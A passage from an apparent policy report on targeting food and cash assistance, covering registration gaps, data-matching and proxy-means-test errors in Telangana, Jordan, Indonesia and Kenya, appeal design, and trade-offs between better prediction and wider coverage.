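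In the three-region example, filling the North first would reach 32,000 stunted children without scoring any households. A national ranking with the 29% recall of the African wealth indices would reach about 30,450. The best model in the African study, which also used individual facts, had a recall of 33%. It would reach about 34,650 children here, or about 31,200 if scoring took a tenth of the budget. Filling the North first is competitive because the predictions are weak, but it leaves out all 65,000 stunted children in the South and the City. The model counts only total gains, so it includes no penalty for leaving out a region.

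Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, object to two of the assumptions, arguing that staff who go from door to door have no prior knowledge of who is well off and that visiting people costs money under either method. In their model, outreach workers visit homes to prevent evictions. Moving to the next property in a neighbourhood costs 1, and moving to another neighbourhood costs between 3 and 50. Under the area method, workers visit every property in the neighbourhoods with the most high-risk properties, while under the targeted method they visit only high-risk properties. Their measure, RENT, is the number of evictions found by the area method divided by the number found by the targeted method on the same budget, so a figure below 1 favours targeting.

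The comparison covered about 26,800 properties in and around St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Targeting properties by their individual risk scores prevented more evictions than the area method in almost every case. In one scenario, where a visit cut the chance of eviction by 30% and the budget covered every property in three neighbourhoods, targeting prevented an expected 67 evictions in St. Louis County, against 12 for the area method. The area method did as well only in the county, when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods was very expensive, and workers had to visit properties in strict order of risk. Individual scores helped because high-risk properties were widely scattered, even in a segregated city.

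The two results differ largely because their settings differ. Only 8.5% of the St. Louis properties were high risk, so a worker who knocked on every door would waste most visits. In the North, two children in five are stunted, so the worker would waste far fewer. The risk scores also cost nothing in the model of Mashiat and colleagues, whereas a food programme usually has to interview families to score them. The argument of Mashiat and colleagues therefore applies best to rare conditions that officials can predict from existing records. Shirali's model fits common conditions in very unequal areas, where teachers or health workers already know the families.

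Privacy is another reason to choose areas, since a family's place on a list for the poor reveals that it is poor. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) adds a mathematical privacy guarantee to Shirali's model. Each person learns only whether they will get help, and changing one person's data must barely affect what everyone else learns. The paper develops private versions of both methods and finds that the strictness of the guarantee has little effect on which is better. The loss from adding privacy shrinks as the population grows, so it could still matter in a small programme.

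Their area method also helps everyone in the chosen areas, without assuming that staff can spot the well-off. Jacobsen and Kohli still found it more efficient when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high, and individual welfare is hard to predict. The last condition is common in nutrition work, particularly for wasting, which household facts predict only a little better than chance.

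## Running the list: registration, appeals and updating

Researchers measure a formula's errors on survey data from families that interviewers have already found and questioned. A ministry has to find the families itself, rely on other agencies' records, and question people who know their answers affect whether they get support. The resulting errors add to the prediction error, and a more accurate model would not remove them.

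The best-documented cases involve different methods of selection, and only two of them clearly use a model to predict living standards.

| Programme | How it selects families | Predicts living standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised food in Telangana, India | Software matches people across government databases and flags families that break fixed rules, such as the ban on owning a car | No |
| Monthly cash in Jordan | Fixed rules applied to government records, then a proxy means test | Yes |
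| Social assistance in Indonesia | A proxy means test ranks families in ten bands, with checks against linked records | Yes |
| Refugee rations in Kenya | Four categories of need, based on registration data | Unclear |
| Cash in an Ethiopian experiment | Community leaders choose | No |

Telangana's software uses machine learning to judge whether two records belong to the same person, so its mistakes are evidence about data matching, not about the accuracy of a proxy means test.

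### Families who never register

Jordan's main cash programme, the Unified Cash Transfer, still widely called Takaful, its old name, takes applications online. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which draws on 70 interviews, mostly with applicants, reports that 35% of the population lacked mobile broadband and 21% had no mobile phone. In a 2020 survey of 3,203 families, 74% of those in the south had applied at a registration centre, compared with 28% in the central region, which includes the capital.

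Getting help with the form also costs money. One man paid 2 dinars for a bus and 3 dinars to a shop that submitted his application, then 3.5 dinars to withdraw his first payment. These costs reduced his benefit from 101 dinars (about $142) to 92.5. Another applicant had to persuade his landlord to sign a tenancy agreement and then invent a house number, because houses in his area have none.

The National Aid Fund, the agency that runs the programme, replied that people could apply at 68 branches and 290 registration centres, or through mobile units that visit remote areas. But it planned to wind down the extra services because it believed more people were comfortable applying online. The interviews show why people gave up, but nobody knows how many did, because the Fund's data does not include people who never applied.

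Low registration can cancel out the benefit of a good model. If registration has nothing to do with the score, the share of needy families that a programme actually reaches is

share registered × share of those selected × share of those paid.

If 80% of needy families register, the formula selects 60% of them, and 95% of those selected receive their money, the programme reaches 46% of needy families, although a test on survey data would have shown a recall of 60%. Raising the model's recall to 65% would lift the result to 49%, and registering 90% of needy families would lift it to 51%. Failed payments are often the smallest of these losses. *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (Janz and Nimeh, 2025) reports that, among families that applied to Jordan's programme in 2022, about 2.5% of those who ranked as eligible received no payments.

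An analysis of Indonesia's March 2025 national household survey, described by a Mandiri Institute analyst in The Jakarta Post, found that about a third of the very poorest households received no social assistance in 2025. These households could include families missing from the registry, families whose scores were too high, and eligible families who were never paid. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a survey team would have to ask each household whether it had registered and which band it was in.

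Linking more databases may not help find the missing families. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, notes that a salaried worker has fairly consistent wage and tax records, while someone who sells food from home may have almost none.

### Wrong and outdated records

In 2016, Telangana began using software called Samagra Vedika to check who qualified for subsidised food. It combines data on each person from as many as 30 government databases. Names and addresses differ between databases, so the software looks for close matches. It flags a family as ineligible if it finds a car, a regular job or a business in a member's name. Officials could overrule the software only by giving reasons and evidence.

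Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who lives with 12 relatives in three rooms. In 2016 the state cancelled the card that entitled her family to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, about a fortieth of the market price. In 2021 it rejected the renewal because the software had mistaken her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

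The state government has said the software attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the state counted as a case. Suppose that 100,000 families have food cards and 2,000 of them own a car. The software finds 1,900 of these owners and wrongly attributes a car to 980 (1%) of the other 98,000 families. It classifies nearly 99% of all families correctly, but 34% of the families it flags (980 of 2,880) own no car.

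A court case produced a better estimate. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-check the roughly 1.9 million cards it had deleted since 2016. By July, 491,899 families had applied. Officials had processed 205,734 of the applications and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The rate covers only families that applied, about a quarter of those deleted, and it could be higher or lower among the rest. It also includes refusals for any reason, so the software may not have caused all of them. The software also cannot account for all of the 1.86 million cancellations often quoted, because that count starts in 2014, two years before the state introduced the software.

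Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, replied that the old system of personal visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said departments had tested the software on samples and found it very accurate. The department refused to release the source code or the data formats, saying the company that built the system had rights over them. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the journalists that a government has to justify the cost of such a system by finding enough fraud. This gives it a reason to accept looser matches, which wrongly exclude more families.

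Jordan's programme uses both matching and prediction. It first applies fixed rules to records from dozens of agencies. For example, a car less than five years old disqualifies a family. It then estimates the remaining families' income with a proxy means test fitted to a 2017–18 survey. It takes the higher of this estimate and the family's reported income and divides it by household size. In 2022, the cut-off was 119.2 dinars a month per person.

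Dividing household income by the number of members can give a badly wrong figure, because the Fund counts only members with Jordanian citizenship, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass theirs on to their children. Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman it calls Fatima, who had an Egyptian husband, four children and a household income of 300 dinars a month. The household had 50 dinars per person, but the formula would count only Fatima and get 300. Cleaner data would not correct this error, because it comes from the rule on who is counted.

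Outdated records cause other errors. One man lost his claim because official records still listed a car he had transferred to someone else 15 days earlier. The Fund accepts that its profiles can be out of date when people do not report changes to the relevant agency.

Between February and September 2022, the Fund corrected errors in the income data and other records. Janz and Nimeh found that falling just on the eligible side of the cut-off raised a family's chance of payment by 73 percentage points when they ranked families using the February data, but by only 36 points using the September data. Within seven months, the list of recipients no longer closely matched the updated ranking. The Fund removed nobody for becoming better off until the summer of 2024, so its payments continued to reflect the original ranking for about two years.

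An error in a shared registry can affect every program that uses it. In 2024, the government approved a plan to use Jordan's registry for five more services, including health insurance and energy support, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). This spares poor families repeated applications, but a family with a car wrongly listed in its name could then lose several kinds of help at once.

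### Answers shaped by the rules

Applicants have more reason to lie than the people surveyed to fit the formula, because benefits depend on applicants' answers. The Mandiri analyst simulated adding a motorcycle and an air conditioner to the record of a family in Indonesia's second-lowest band. The family moved to the fifth band, where it could lose some subsidies. The estimated welfare scores of neighbouring bands in the middle of the distribution differ by only 10% to 14%, so concealing one appliance can make a large difference to what a family receives.

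John McCarthy's *Who gets help and why* (Development Policy Centre, 2026) reports that his team's interviews and fieldwork in rural Indonesia found some respondents hiding assets to look poorer. In the Jordanian village of Burbaita, a community activist had six or seven cars registered in his name for neighbours who wanted to qualify and who used the cars to fetch water and food. Hiding a car there may be closer to correcting a bad indicator than to fraud, but a formula cannot distinguish the two. The Fund says that about 25% of recipients own a car, so an older vehicle does not rule a family out.

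Other applicants made themselves look richer. Several told Human Rights Watch that the online form rejected any application in which living expenses exceeded income, although many poor families cover the gap with loans or help from relatives. Ten said they had raised their reported income or lowered their reported expenses so that the form would accept their application. The Fund disputed this and said it accepted expenses up to about 20% above income.

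Because the programme uses the higher of reported and estimated income, a family can lose its place by reporting a higher figure. For example, a couple with a true income of 220 dinars and an estimate of 200 score 110 dinars per person if they report accurately, which is below the cut-off. If they report 250 dinars to satisfy the form, their score becomes 125 and they are refused.

Eligibility rules can also affect whether people work. Indonesia paid temporary cash transfers in 2005, 2008 and 2013, and the later rounds ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. In the year after those rounds, formal employment fell by about 8% and total employment by about 2%, though the effects were short-lived. Recipients became less likely to enter formal work, but no more likely to leave it. Pritadrajati suggests that people near the cut-off feared a formal job would make their income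 visible to the government and disqualify them from future help.

Evidence that families avoid buying assets is weaker. In Jordan, recipients near the cut-off were about eight percentage points less likely to own a car after two years than similar families without the benefit. Janz and Nimeh mention that recipients may have avoided buying cars to stay eligible, but they could not test this. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they started from the corrected September records, and results from their second method suggest that it arose mainly because other families bought cars.

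### Officials who change or disown the list

In two of the Indonesian communities that McCarthy and colleagues studied, residents ranked households themselves. The government's main cash programme reached 44% of the households that residents considered poor in one community and 23% in the other. Part of the mismatch may be because residents and the government defined poverty differently, and two communities are weak evidence of the national rate.

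The fieldwork better explains the mismatch. Interviewers took shortcuts because they were short of time. Village heads received lists drawn up by others that left out families they thought deserving, and they avoided conflict by denying responsibility for the lists. Some then shared out benefits informally to calm resentment. An evaluation that relied on the official list in such a village would misstate who received help and how much.

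The government responded by tightening the list. Indonesian media reported in September 2025 that 45% of social assistance recipients might have been wrongly chosen. Officials began checking 12 million recipients and removed more than 1.9 million, which set off protests and complaints from people who said the system had made a mistake. The removals were about 16% of the recipients under review, so this figure and the 45% probably measure different things.

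Local discretion can also improve a list. *Targeting Social Assistance in Fragile Settings* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in 180 Ethiopian villages in which community leaders received real money to distribute. The researchers randomly varied the size of the budget and whether leaders set their own criteria or followed fixed ones. Leaders who set their own criteria left out fewer of the most deprived households and fewer of those affected by armed conflict.

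Leaders also spread money thinly. When the researchers halved the budget, the chance that a household received anything fell by only 8 to 9 percentage points, or about a tenth, while the average payment fell by 43%. If a nutrition programme relies on local leaders, a funding cut would probably leave almost as many families receiving smaller rations, which may be too small to improve anyone's diet.

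Leaders were more likely to favour their connections when the money was real, when budgets were larger and, surprisingly, when they had to follow fixed criteria. Abay and colleagues suggest that written rules can serve as a pretext when nobody checks whether leaders follow them. IFPRI's summary *Who gets what?* (2026) also concludes that discretion improved targeting. The leaders chose from people they knew, so the result is stronger evidence for letting local staff add families to a list than for letting them remove families without review.

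### Refusals that people cannot contest

In 2025, after funding fell, Kenya's government and aid agencies stopped giving all refugees in the country's main camps the same ration. The government worked with WFP and the United Nations refugee agency to develop a new system that sorted households into four categories. According to Yahya's *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025), category 1, the most vulnerable, still received food, and category 2 received a smaller amount. "Partially" self-reliant families in category 3 lost their rations, and "fully" self-reliant families in category 4 lost all assistance.

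In August 2025, 512,887 people received food, 69% of the refugee population, according to WFP's *Kenya Country Brief* (2025). Roughly 230,000 people were left without rations. Officials had collected demographic and socioeconomic data on 138,056 households, which WFP planned to set priorities with. Such data could be used in a statistical score or a set of fixed criteria, and it is unclear which one determines a family's category.

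No comparable figures exist for how often the categories were wrong. Yahya, a refugee and researcher who lives in the Kakuma camp, writes that some better-off families kept their food while many in extreme need lost it. Protesters burned down a food distribution centre, and an unconfirmed number of refugees died when police intervened. Yahya, who is personally affected by the change, found no accessible way to contest a category. This is one resident's account, but it is consistent with the lack of any published count of appeals or corrections.

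Wrongly excluding a household from food rations can also exclude its children from nutrition programmes. WFP planned to limit preventive feeding to periods when acute malnutrition exceeded 10%, and to children in households that already received food. A child in a wrongly excluded household would get neither the ration nor preventive feeding, and would qualify for treatment only after becoming malnourished. Pakistan's Nashonuma programme has a similar weakness, since a mother cannot join if her household is wrongly left out of the cash scheme.

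WFP reports that malnutrition worsened in the Kenyan camps during 2025. But rations had also fallen to 32% of the minimum food basket by mid-year, so the trend cannot show how much harm came from placing households in the wrong categories.

Jordan has a complaints system, but for years it was overloaded. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It had assigned 107 employees to the whole programme, which meant more than 900 appeals for each employee. Families that missed out were told only that they were "not among the poorest". In a 2020 survey, 75% of applicants did not know they could complain about registration. Fatima appealed, and the Fund confirmed its decision without giving a reason.

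The programme grew from 120,000 households in 2022 to 198,868 in 2025, according to The Jordan Times' *13.5% of population supported by monthly cash transfers*. Outsiders can now examine the formula more easily. The Fund refused in 2023 to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators and weights, but Janz and Nimeh include the model in an appendix.

There is less evidence of progress on appeals. The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) reports about 352,000 cases between November 2020 and September 2024, of which staff resolved more than 98%. These include simple enquiries, and staff may have resolved some cases by confirming the refusal. To check a complaint, staff use the applicant's national identity number to find the original application and the reason for the refusal. If the record itself is wrong, this check can repeat the error.

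An outside evaluation in 2021–22 found that 97% of callers who reached an agent got the support they needed, but this figure excludes callers who could not get through. The evaluation also found slow responses and low public awareness. Jordan planned to launch a new social registry by June 2026, with temporary arrangements for complaints during the change, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026).

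### What a working appeal needs

When an office refuses a family, it should state the fact that decided the case. A family told only that it is "not among the poorest" has nothing to check. Bismillah Bee could challenge her refusal because officials cited a car that her family supposedly owned, and a local charity helped her find its registration number and trace the real owner. When she proved the mistake, officials gave a different reason, that her family's income was too high, which was also untrue. Offices should therefore have to give all their reasons at the start.

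Appeals also need a deadline. Suppose a programme gives supplements to children until they are two, and wrongly rejects a child aged six months. If the appeal takes a year, the child loses two thirds of the remaining support even if the family wins. Providing support provisionally whenever an office misses its deadline would protect children and give the office a reason to decide on time.

Someone must have the power to overrule the score, and using it should take no more effort than accepting the score. In Telangana, officials had to supply evidence only when they disagreed with the software. Requiring a short written reason in both cases would remove that imbalance. The reviewer should also be able to consider facts that the formula leaves out. Correcting records helps a family whose file lists someone else's car, but not one whose answers are all accurate and whose score is still too high.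 A nutrition programme has an unusually good test for such cases, because a health worker can weigh and measure the child.

A programme should reserve places for families whose appeals succeed. If it has 10,000 places and expects 2,000 appeals, of which 15% succeed, it should hold back about 300. Otherwise staff can accept an appeal only by removing another family or exceeding the budget, and they will be reluctant to do either.

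The office should publish reversals by region and group, along with the numbers of refusals and appeals. Suppose two districts each refuse 1,000 families. In the first, 200 appeal and 40 succeed. In the second, 10 appeal and 5 succeed. The first district has more reversals, but half of the appeals in the second were justified, which suggests that many other wrongly refused families there never appealed. Staff can check this by visiting a random sample of families that did not appeal. Such visits would also have shown whether Telangana's 7.5% held for families that never asked for a re-check.

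### Updating the scores

Updating corrects stale records but creates new errors when a programme ranks families against one another. Suppose two provinces have identical families, and officials update the records of only one, adding the motorcycles people have bought since the last survey. The families there now look richer, so families in the other province move into lower bands and take some of their places in the programme, even though they are no poorer. The Mandiri analyst therefore recommends updating the whole country at the same time.

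The analyst also proposes that families who rise above a cut-off should keep their support until officials verify the change, and that those hit by a layoff or the death of a breadwinner should be able to join without waiting for the next reassessment. The second proposal matters most for nutrition because wasting can develop much faster than a family's assets change.

More frequent re-scoring can also give people a stronger reason to avoid formal work, because a new job may appear in the registry within a month and end a family's support soon afterwards. Pritadrajati notes that little is known about how people respond to algorithmic decisions of this kind. Jordan's Fund told Human Rights Watch that it lets families keep the benefit for a year after a member finds formal work, which should weaken that incentive. However, two recipients described losing payments soon after a son found a job,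 so the system may not always apply this grace period.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems include human oversight, record-keeping and data quality checks, and people affected by a decision have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which the law firm Kennedys wrote before the amendment passed. A proxy means test that uses an ordinary regression with fixed weights may fall outside the act's definition of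 AI.

The EU's data protection law already applies, whether or not a system counts as AI. It generally prohibits decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. Where national law allows such decisions, it requires safeguards. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that almost always follows a household score.

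None of the programmes described here operates in the EU, so their applicants depend on national law. In Telangana, that meant going to court. In November 2023, the state's High Court found that another woman, wrongly listed as having a car, was eligible for a food card, but only when the state next issued new ones. In January 2024, Bismillah Bee was still waiting, more than seven years after the state cancelled her card.

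## Choosing between better prediction and wider coverage

A programme with a working score and registry can spend extra money in two main ways. It can improve its predictions, for example through longer interviews or more frequent surveys, or it can enrol more households. Either can raise the share of needy households that get support, so officials need a way to compare the gains.

### The share of the worst-off that a list reaches

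Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that wants to reach everyone below some level of welfare. It ranks people by predicted welfare and serves them from the bottom until the places run out. If true and predicted welfare, or their logarithms, follow normal curves, the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches is

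V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β.

- V is recall, the share of the worst-off who get a place.
- α is coverage, the share of the population with a place.
- β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off.
- ρ is the correlation between predicted and true welfare, the square root of the model's R².
- Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction α of people below it. For 20% it is −0.84.
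- Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the chance that two standard normal quantities with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively.

Φ₂ is therefore the share of the whole population that is both selected and worst-off, and dividing it by β gives V, the share of the worst-off who are selected. If the worst-off are 20% of people, coverage is 20% and R² is 0.25, then ρ is 0.5, Φ₂ is 0.087 and V is 0.087 ÷ 0.2, or 44%.

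| | Coverage | R² | Worst-off people reached | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.25 | 44% | 44% |
| Better model | 20% | 0.50 | 57% | 57% |
| More places | 40% | 0.25 | 69% | 34% |

Doubling R² reaches another 13% of the worst-off, compared with another 25% from doubling the number of places. With the weaker model, coverage of 30% would reach about 58% of the worst-off, so doubling R² has roughly the same effect as adding 50% more places.

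### The prediction-access ratio

The prediction-access ratio is the gain in V from a given increase in coverage, divided by the gain from a given improvement in the model. Perdomo introduced it in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023). The ratio in the table is 25 ÷ 13, or about 1.9. The agency should therefore buy the extra places unless they cost more than 1.9 times as much as the better model.

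The ratio depends heavily on the starting point. For small steps of equal size, it is about 2.7 at the one in the table, but about 56 if the agency has places for only 1% of people. With so few places, about 70% of those selected are among the worst-off, so a better model has few mistakes to correct. Even perfect prediction would raise recall only from about 3.6% to 5%.

Better prediction helps more than wider coverage when the model is very weak or nearly perfect. The next table compares raising coverage by five percentage points with raising R² by 0.05, starting from 20% coverage and a worst-off group of 20%.

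| Starting R² | Worst-off people reached | Gain from more coverage | Gain from a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 20% | 5 points | 9 points |
| 0.25 | 44% | 7 points | 3 points |
| 0.95 | 87% | 8 points | 13 points |

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" for this reason. They prove that a small increase in coverage does at least as much good as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off are between 3% and 50% of people, and the program has no more places than there are worst-off people. The proxy means tests from nine African countries, with R² between 0.32 and 0.64, are inside that range. A score for wasting may be below it, because household facts predict wasting only a little better than chance. In that case, even a modest improvement in prediction would be valuable, if it were possible.

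The researchers also tested the idea on German jobseekers. They trained a model on unemployment spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells that began in 2015, where its R² was 0.15. To reach three quarters of the people at highest risk of long unemployment, the employment office would have had to screen as many people as were at high risk, plus about another 25% of all jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper reached 1% to 8% fewer high-risk people than the complex model. No comparable study uses body measurements, so the German results support the general pattern but give no figures for a nutrition programme.

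### What the formula leaves out

Real welfare data do not follow normal curves exactly, so the formula can be inaccurate. The African tests had an average R² of 0.53. At that R², the formula gives a recall of 59% when a programme selects the lowest 20% of predictions, but the tests' actual recall was 49%. At 40% coverage, the formula gives 71% and actual recall was 68%. The regressions probably fit households near the average better than they fit the very poor, so the formula may overstate recall for programmes with narrow coverage. Officials who have a survey can avoid this problem by measuring recall directly at several levels of coverage.

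The formula also leaves out costs, which officials have to add separately. Suppose a country has a million households, 200,000 of them in need, and a place costs $100 a year. Doubling coverage from 20% to 40% would cost another $20 million and reach about 50,000 additional needy households, at $400 each. Interviewing every household would cost $13 million at $13 an interview, the median cost in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*. If the interviews raised R² from 0.25 to 0.5, the program would reach about 26,000 additional needy households, at $500 each, so adding places would be the better purchase.

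If the interviews stay useful for three years, they cost $4.3 million a year, or about $170 for each extra household, and improving prediction becomes the better use of money. Wider coverage can therefore have the larger effect and still be the worse choice, because a programme pays for rations every year. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also calculated the ratio for the case where adding places costs four times as much as an equal improvement in prediction. Improving prediction was then the better choice from a wider range of starting points, but adding places was still better when there were very few to begin with.

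Finally, the formula assumes that giving a place to someone who is not in need does no harm. This suits an employment office offering an extra conversation, but in a food programme each such mistake uses up a ration. Doubling the places in the example would raise the number of rations going to households not in need from about 113,000 to 262,000. The assumption fits nutrition work better if the list is used only to choose which children a health worker visits to weigh and measure. Visits cost much less than months of food, so a programme could visit widely and give supplements only to the children who need them.

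### Interviews, places and the size of the ration

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* applies the same reasoning to cash transfers, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Here, better prediction comes from interviewing more families with an existing questionnaire. Registries in low- and middle-income countries cover a median of only 21% of households, and a programme cannot rank families it has no data on. The researchers simulated many combinations of the number of interviews and the number of programme places, with transfers of $100.

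When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, an extra place helped far more than an extra interview but cost nearly eight times as much. A programme that had interviewed 20% of households and had places for 5% was already dividing its money efficiently between the two. As the budget grew, the best plan was to increase both.

The result changed when the researchers valued each transfer by how poor the recipient was. They used a standard formula in which the benefit of a transfer b to a household with consumption w is

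½ × (1/w² − 1/(w + b)²).

Under this formula, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000. This makes finding the very poorest households much more important, and the best plan was to spend much of the initial budget on interviews. A ministry that cares most about severe undernutrition may therefore have reason to pay for better information first.

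A programme can also serve more people by giving each of them less. According to a Food Security Portal brief (2025), transfers may then become too small for a hungry household to buy the staples it needs. In the Ethiopian simulations, with the share of households interviewed fixed at 20%, small budgets did the most good when spent on large transfers to few people, and larger budgets when spent on smaller transfers to many. The Egyptian food-box trial allows a rough comparison for nutrition, because two staple boxes cost about the same as one nutrition-sensitive box. Based on the average effects, two staple boxes would add about two thirds of a food group in total across two households, while one nutrition-sensitive box would add 0.9 in a single household. The total effects on food insecurity would be almost equal. Spending half as much per household to reach twice as many would therefore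 gain little there, and could reduce dietary variety.

Programmes can sometimes improve targeting without collecting more data or covering more places. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that programmes usually treat predicted incomes as if they were true. It proposes adjusting each household's estimated poverty gap, the distance between its income and the poverty line, for the precision of the estimate and the spread of incomes in the population before dividing the budget. In simulations for nine countries, this rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people for the same money, or achieved the same average reduction in the poverty gap with 6.7% less spending. Because the second gain is much smaller, the rule probably works mainly by spreading money over more poor people, so a programme that gives every family the same ration would probably gain less.

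Waiting for better predictions can also delay help until it is too late. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model a planner who learns more about each person every month while the people at highest risk are already being harmed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children each have a 30% chance per month of becoming severely wasted, and the rest have a 2% chance. After three months of observation, about 66 of the 100 high-risk children would already be severely wasted, and even a list that identified all 100 perfectly could protect only the other 34. In the model, acting early is better when risks differ greatly between people or when the budget is large.

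### The case for broad programmes

Kidd and Athias (2020), in *Hit and Miss*, make the best-known case against narrow targeting. They used household surveys from 25 low- and middle-income countries to examine 42 programmes and registries. For each one, they measured coverage and checked who received the benefit. If a scheme reached 7% of families with children, they counted the poorest 7% as its intended recipients. They ranked households by income or consumption excluding the benefit, so that the payments did not make recipients look richer.

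Only six of the 29 schemes that covered less than a quarter of their intended category reached more than half of their intended recipients. Brazil's Bolsa Família had the lowest exclusion error, missing 44% of its intended recipients. Five schemes had exclusion errors above 90%, and a public works programme in Rwanda had the highest, at 97%. Exclusion fell as coverage rose, with a correlation of −0.80.

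Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because even a lottery produces fewer exclusion errors when there are more places. The table also shows the lottery's exclusion error for each scheme.

| Scheme | Coverage | Exclusion error | Exclusion error of a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, public works | 2% | 97% | 98% |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support Programme | 8% | 73% | 92% |
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | 14% | 44% | 86% |
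| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| South Africa, Child Support Grant | 71% | 13% | 29% |
| Mongolia, universal child benefit | 98% | 2% | 2% |

Bolsa Família and South Africa's much broader grant each made about half as many errors as a lottery would have, while the Rwandan scheme made almost as many. Narrow targeting can therefore work fairly well, but in most of these countries it did not. Kidd and Athias attribute much of Brazil's success to its quotas for each municipality, which suggests that how places were divided between areas mattered as well as the test applied to families.

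### The World Bank's reply

*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, published by the World Bank in 2022, defends targeting as an option at length. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), the Bank cited Kidd's work in that book and conceded that proxy means tests have "inbuilt statistical error" and are difficult for people to understand.

The Bank's main reply is that a small budget makes exclusion unavoidable. *Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the book, gives examples from African countries that were starting to build their systems. In Ethiopia, 34% of people were poor and social assistance covered 8%. In Kenya the figures were 34% and 6%, and in Tanzania 47% and 13%. *7.3 Inclusion and Exclusion Errors in a 10-Person Economy* describes four poor people and two places in a program, so even a perfect choice leaves out half of the poor. The Bank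 therefore recommends judging a targeting method given the budget it had.

The two causes of exclusion are easy to separate when a programme has fewer places than people in its target group. If the programme covers a share α of the population and the target group is a share β, even a perfect list would miss 1 − α/β of the group. Any exclusion beyond that comes from ranking families wrongly or failing to register and pay the right ones. Kidd and Athias also report how many of the poorest fifth each scheme missed, so this can be calculated for their data.

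| Scheme | Poorest fifth left out | Caused by too few places | Caused by choosing or enrolling the wrong families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 85% | 65 points | 20 points |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support Programme | 79% | 59 points | 20 points |
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | 51% | 30 points | 21 points |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 69% | 1 point | 68 points |
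| Philippines, Pantawid | 46% | 0 points | 46 points |

In the 2015 survey of the Benazir programme, from which Nashonuma draws its mothers, about three quarters of the exclusion came from having too few places, which a better score could not have fixed. In northern Kenya, almost all of the exclusion came from how families were chosen and enrolled.

The budget argument does not apply to the first set of figures, though, because Kidd and Athias set each scheme's target group equal to its coverage. A shortage of places therefore cannot explain errors of 73% or 97%.

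The Bank's second argument is a better answer. Exclusion error gives a missed family just inside the cut-off the same weight as the poorest family in the country. When a scheme aims at the poorest 7%, most of its mistakes may involve families only slightly better off than those it targets. Kidd and Athias themselves cite findings that Indonesia's Program Keluarga Harapan was good at avoiding the rich but reached few of the very poorest. About 70% of its recipients were in the poorest 40% of the population, but it missed 93% of its target group, which was then the poorest 5%.

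The Bank therefore prefers to measure how much each dollar reduces the poverty gap. Across the cash programmes in its data, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of beneficiaries from the poorest fifth was associated with another 10 cents of poverty reduction per dollar, while total coverage had almost no relationship with poverty reduction per dollar. This favours narrow programmes when the budget is fixed, but the measure tracks income poverty, not nutrition. Since about three quarters of undernourished people in the African surveys lived outside the poorest fifth of households, a programme could score very well and still miss most undernourished children.

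The two sides also disagree about whether the budget is fixed. Supporters of universal benefits argue that voters will pay more for a programme that serves them too. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* calls the evidence for this weak. Kidd and Athias accept that universal programmes cost more and argue that governments should pay. Dropping the score would not save enough to fund universal programmes, because registries cost about 1% to 3% of the benefits they help to distribute in middle-income countries, and 7% to 8% in low-income countries with new systems.

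### Options between a narrow list and universal support

A nutrition programme can also select by age or place, or use a score only to exclude the richest families. The table roughly compares these options using the earlier example of three regions with 400,000 children, 105,000 of them stunted. It assumes that all the children are under five, that two fifths are under two, and that stunting is equally common at every age. The last row uses malnutrition rates from the Nepalese survey, which were 26% in the richest fifth of households and 43% overall. If each fifth had the same number of children, the richest fifth would contain about 12% of the malnourished children.

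| Rule | Places needed | Stunted children reached | Places per stunted child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth by wealth index, with 29% recall | 80,000 | 30,450 | 2.6 |
| Every child in the North | 100,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Every child under two | 160,000 | 42,000 | 3.8 |
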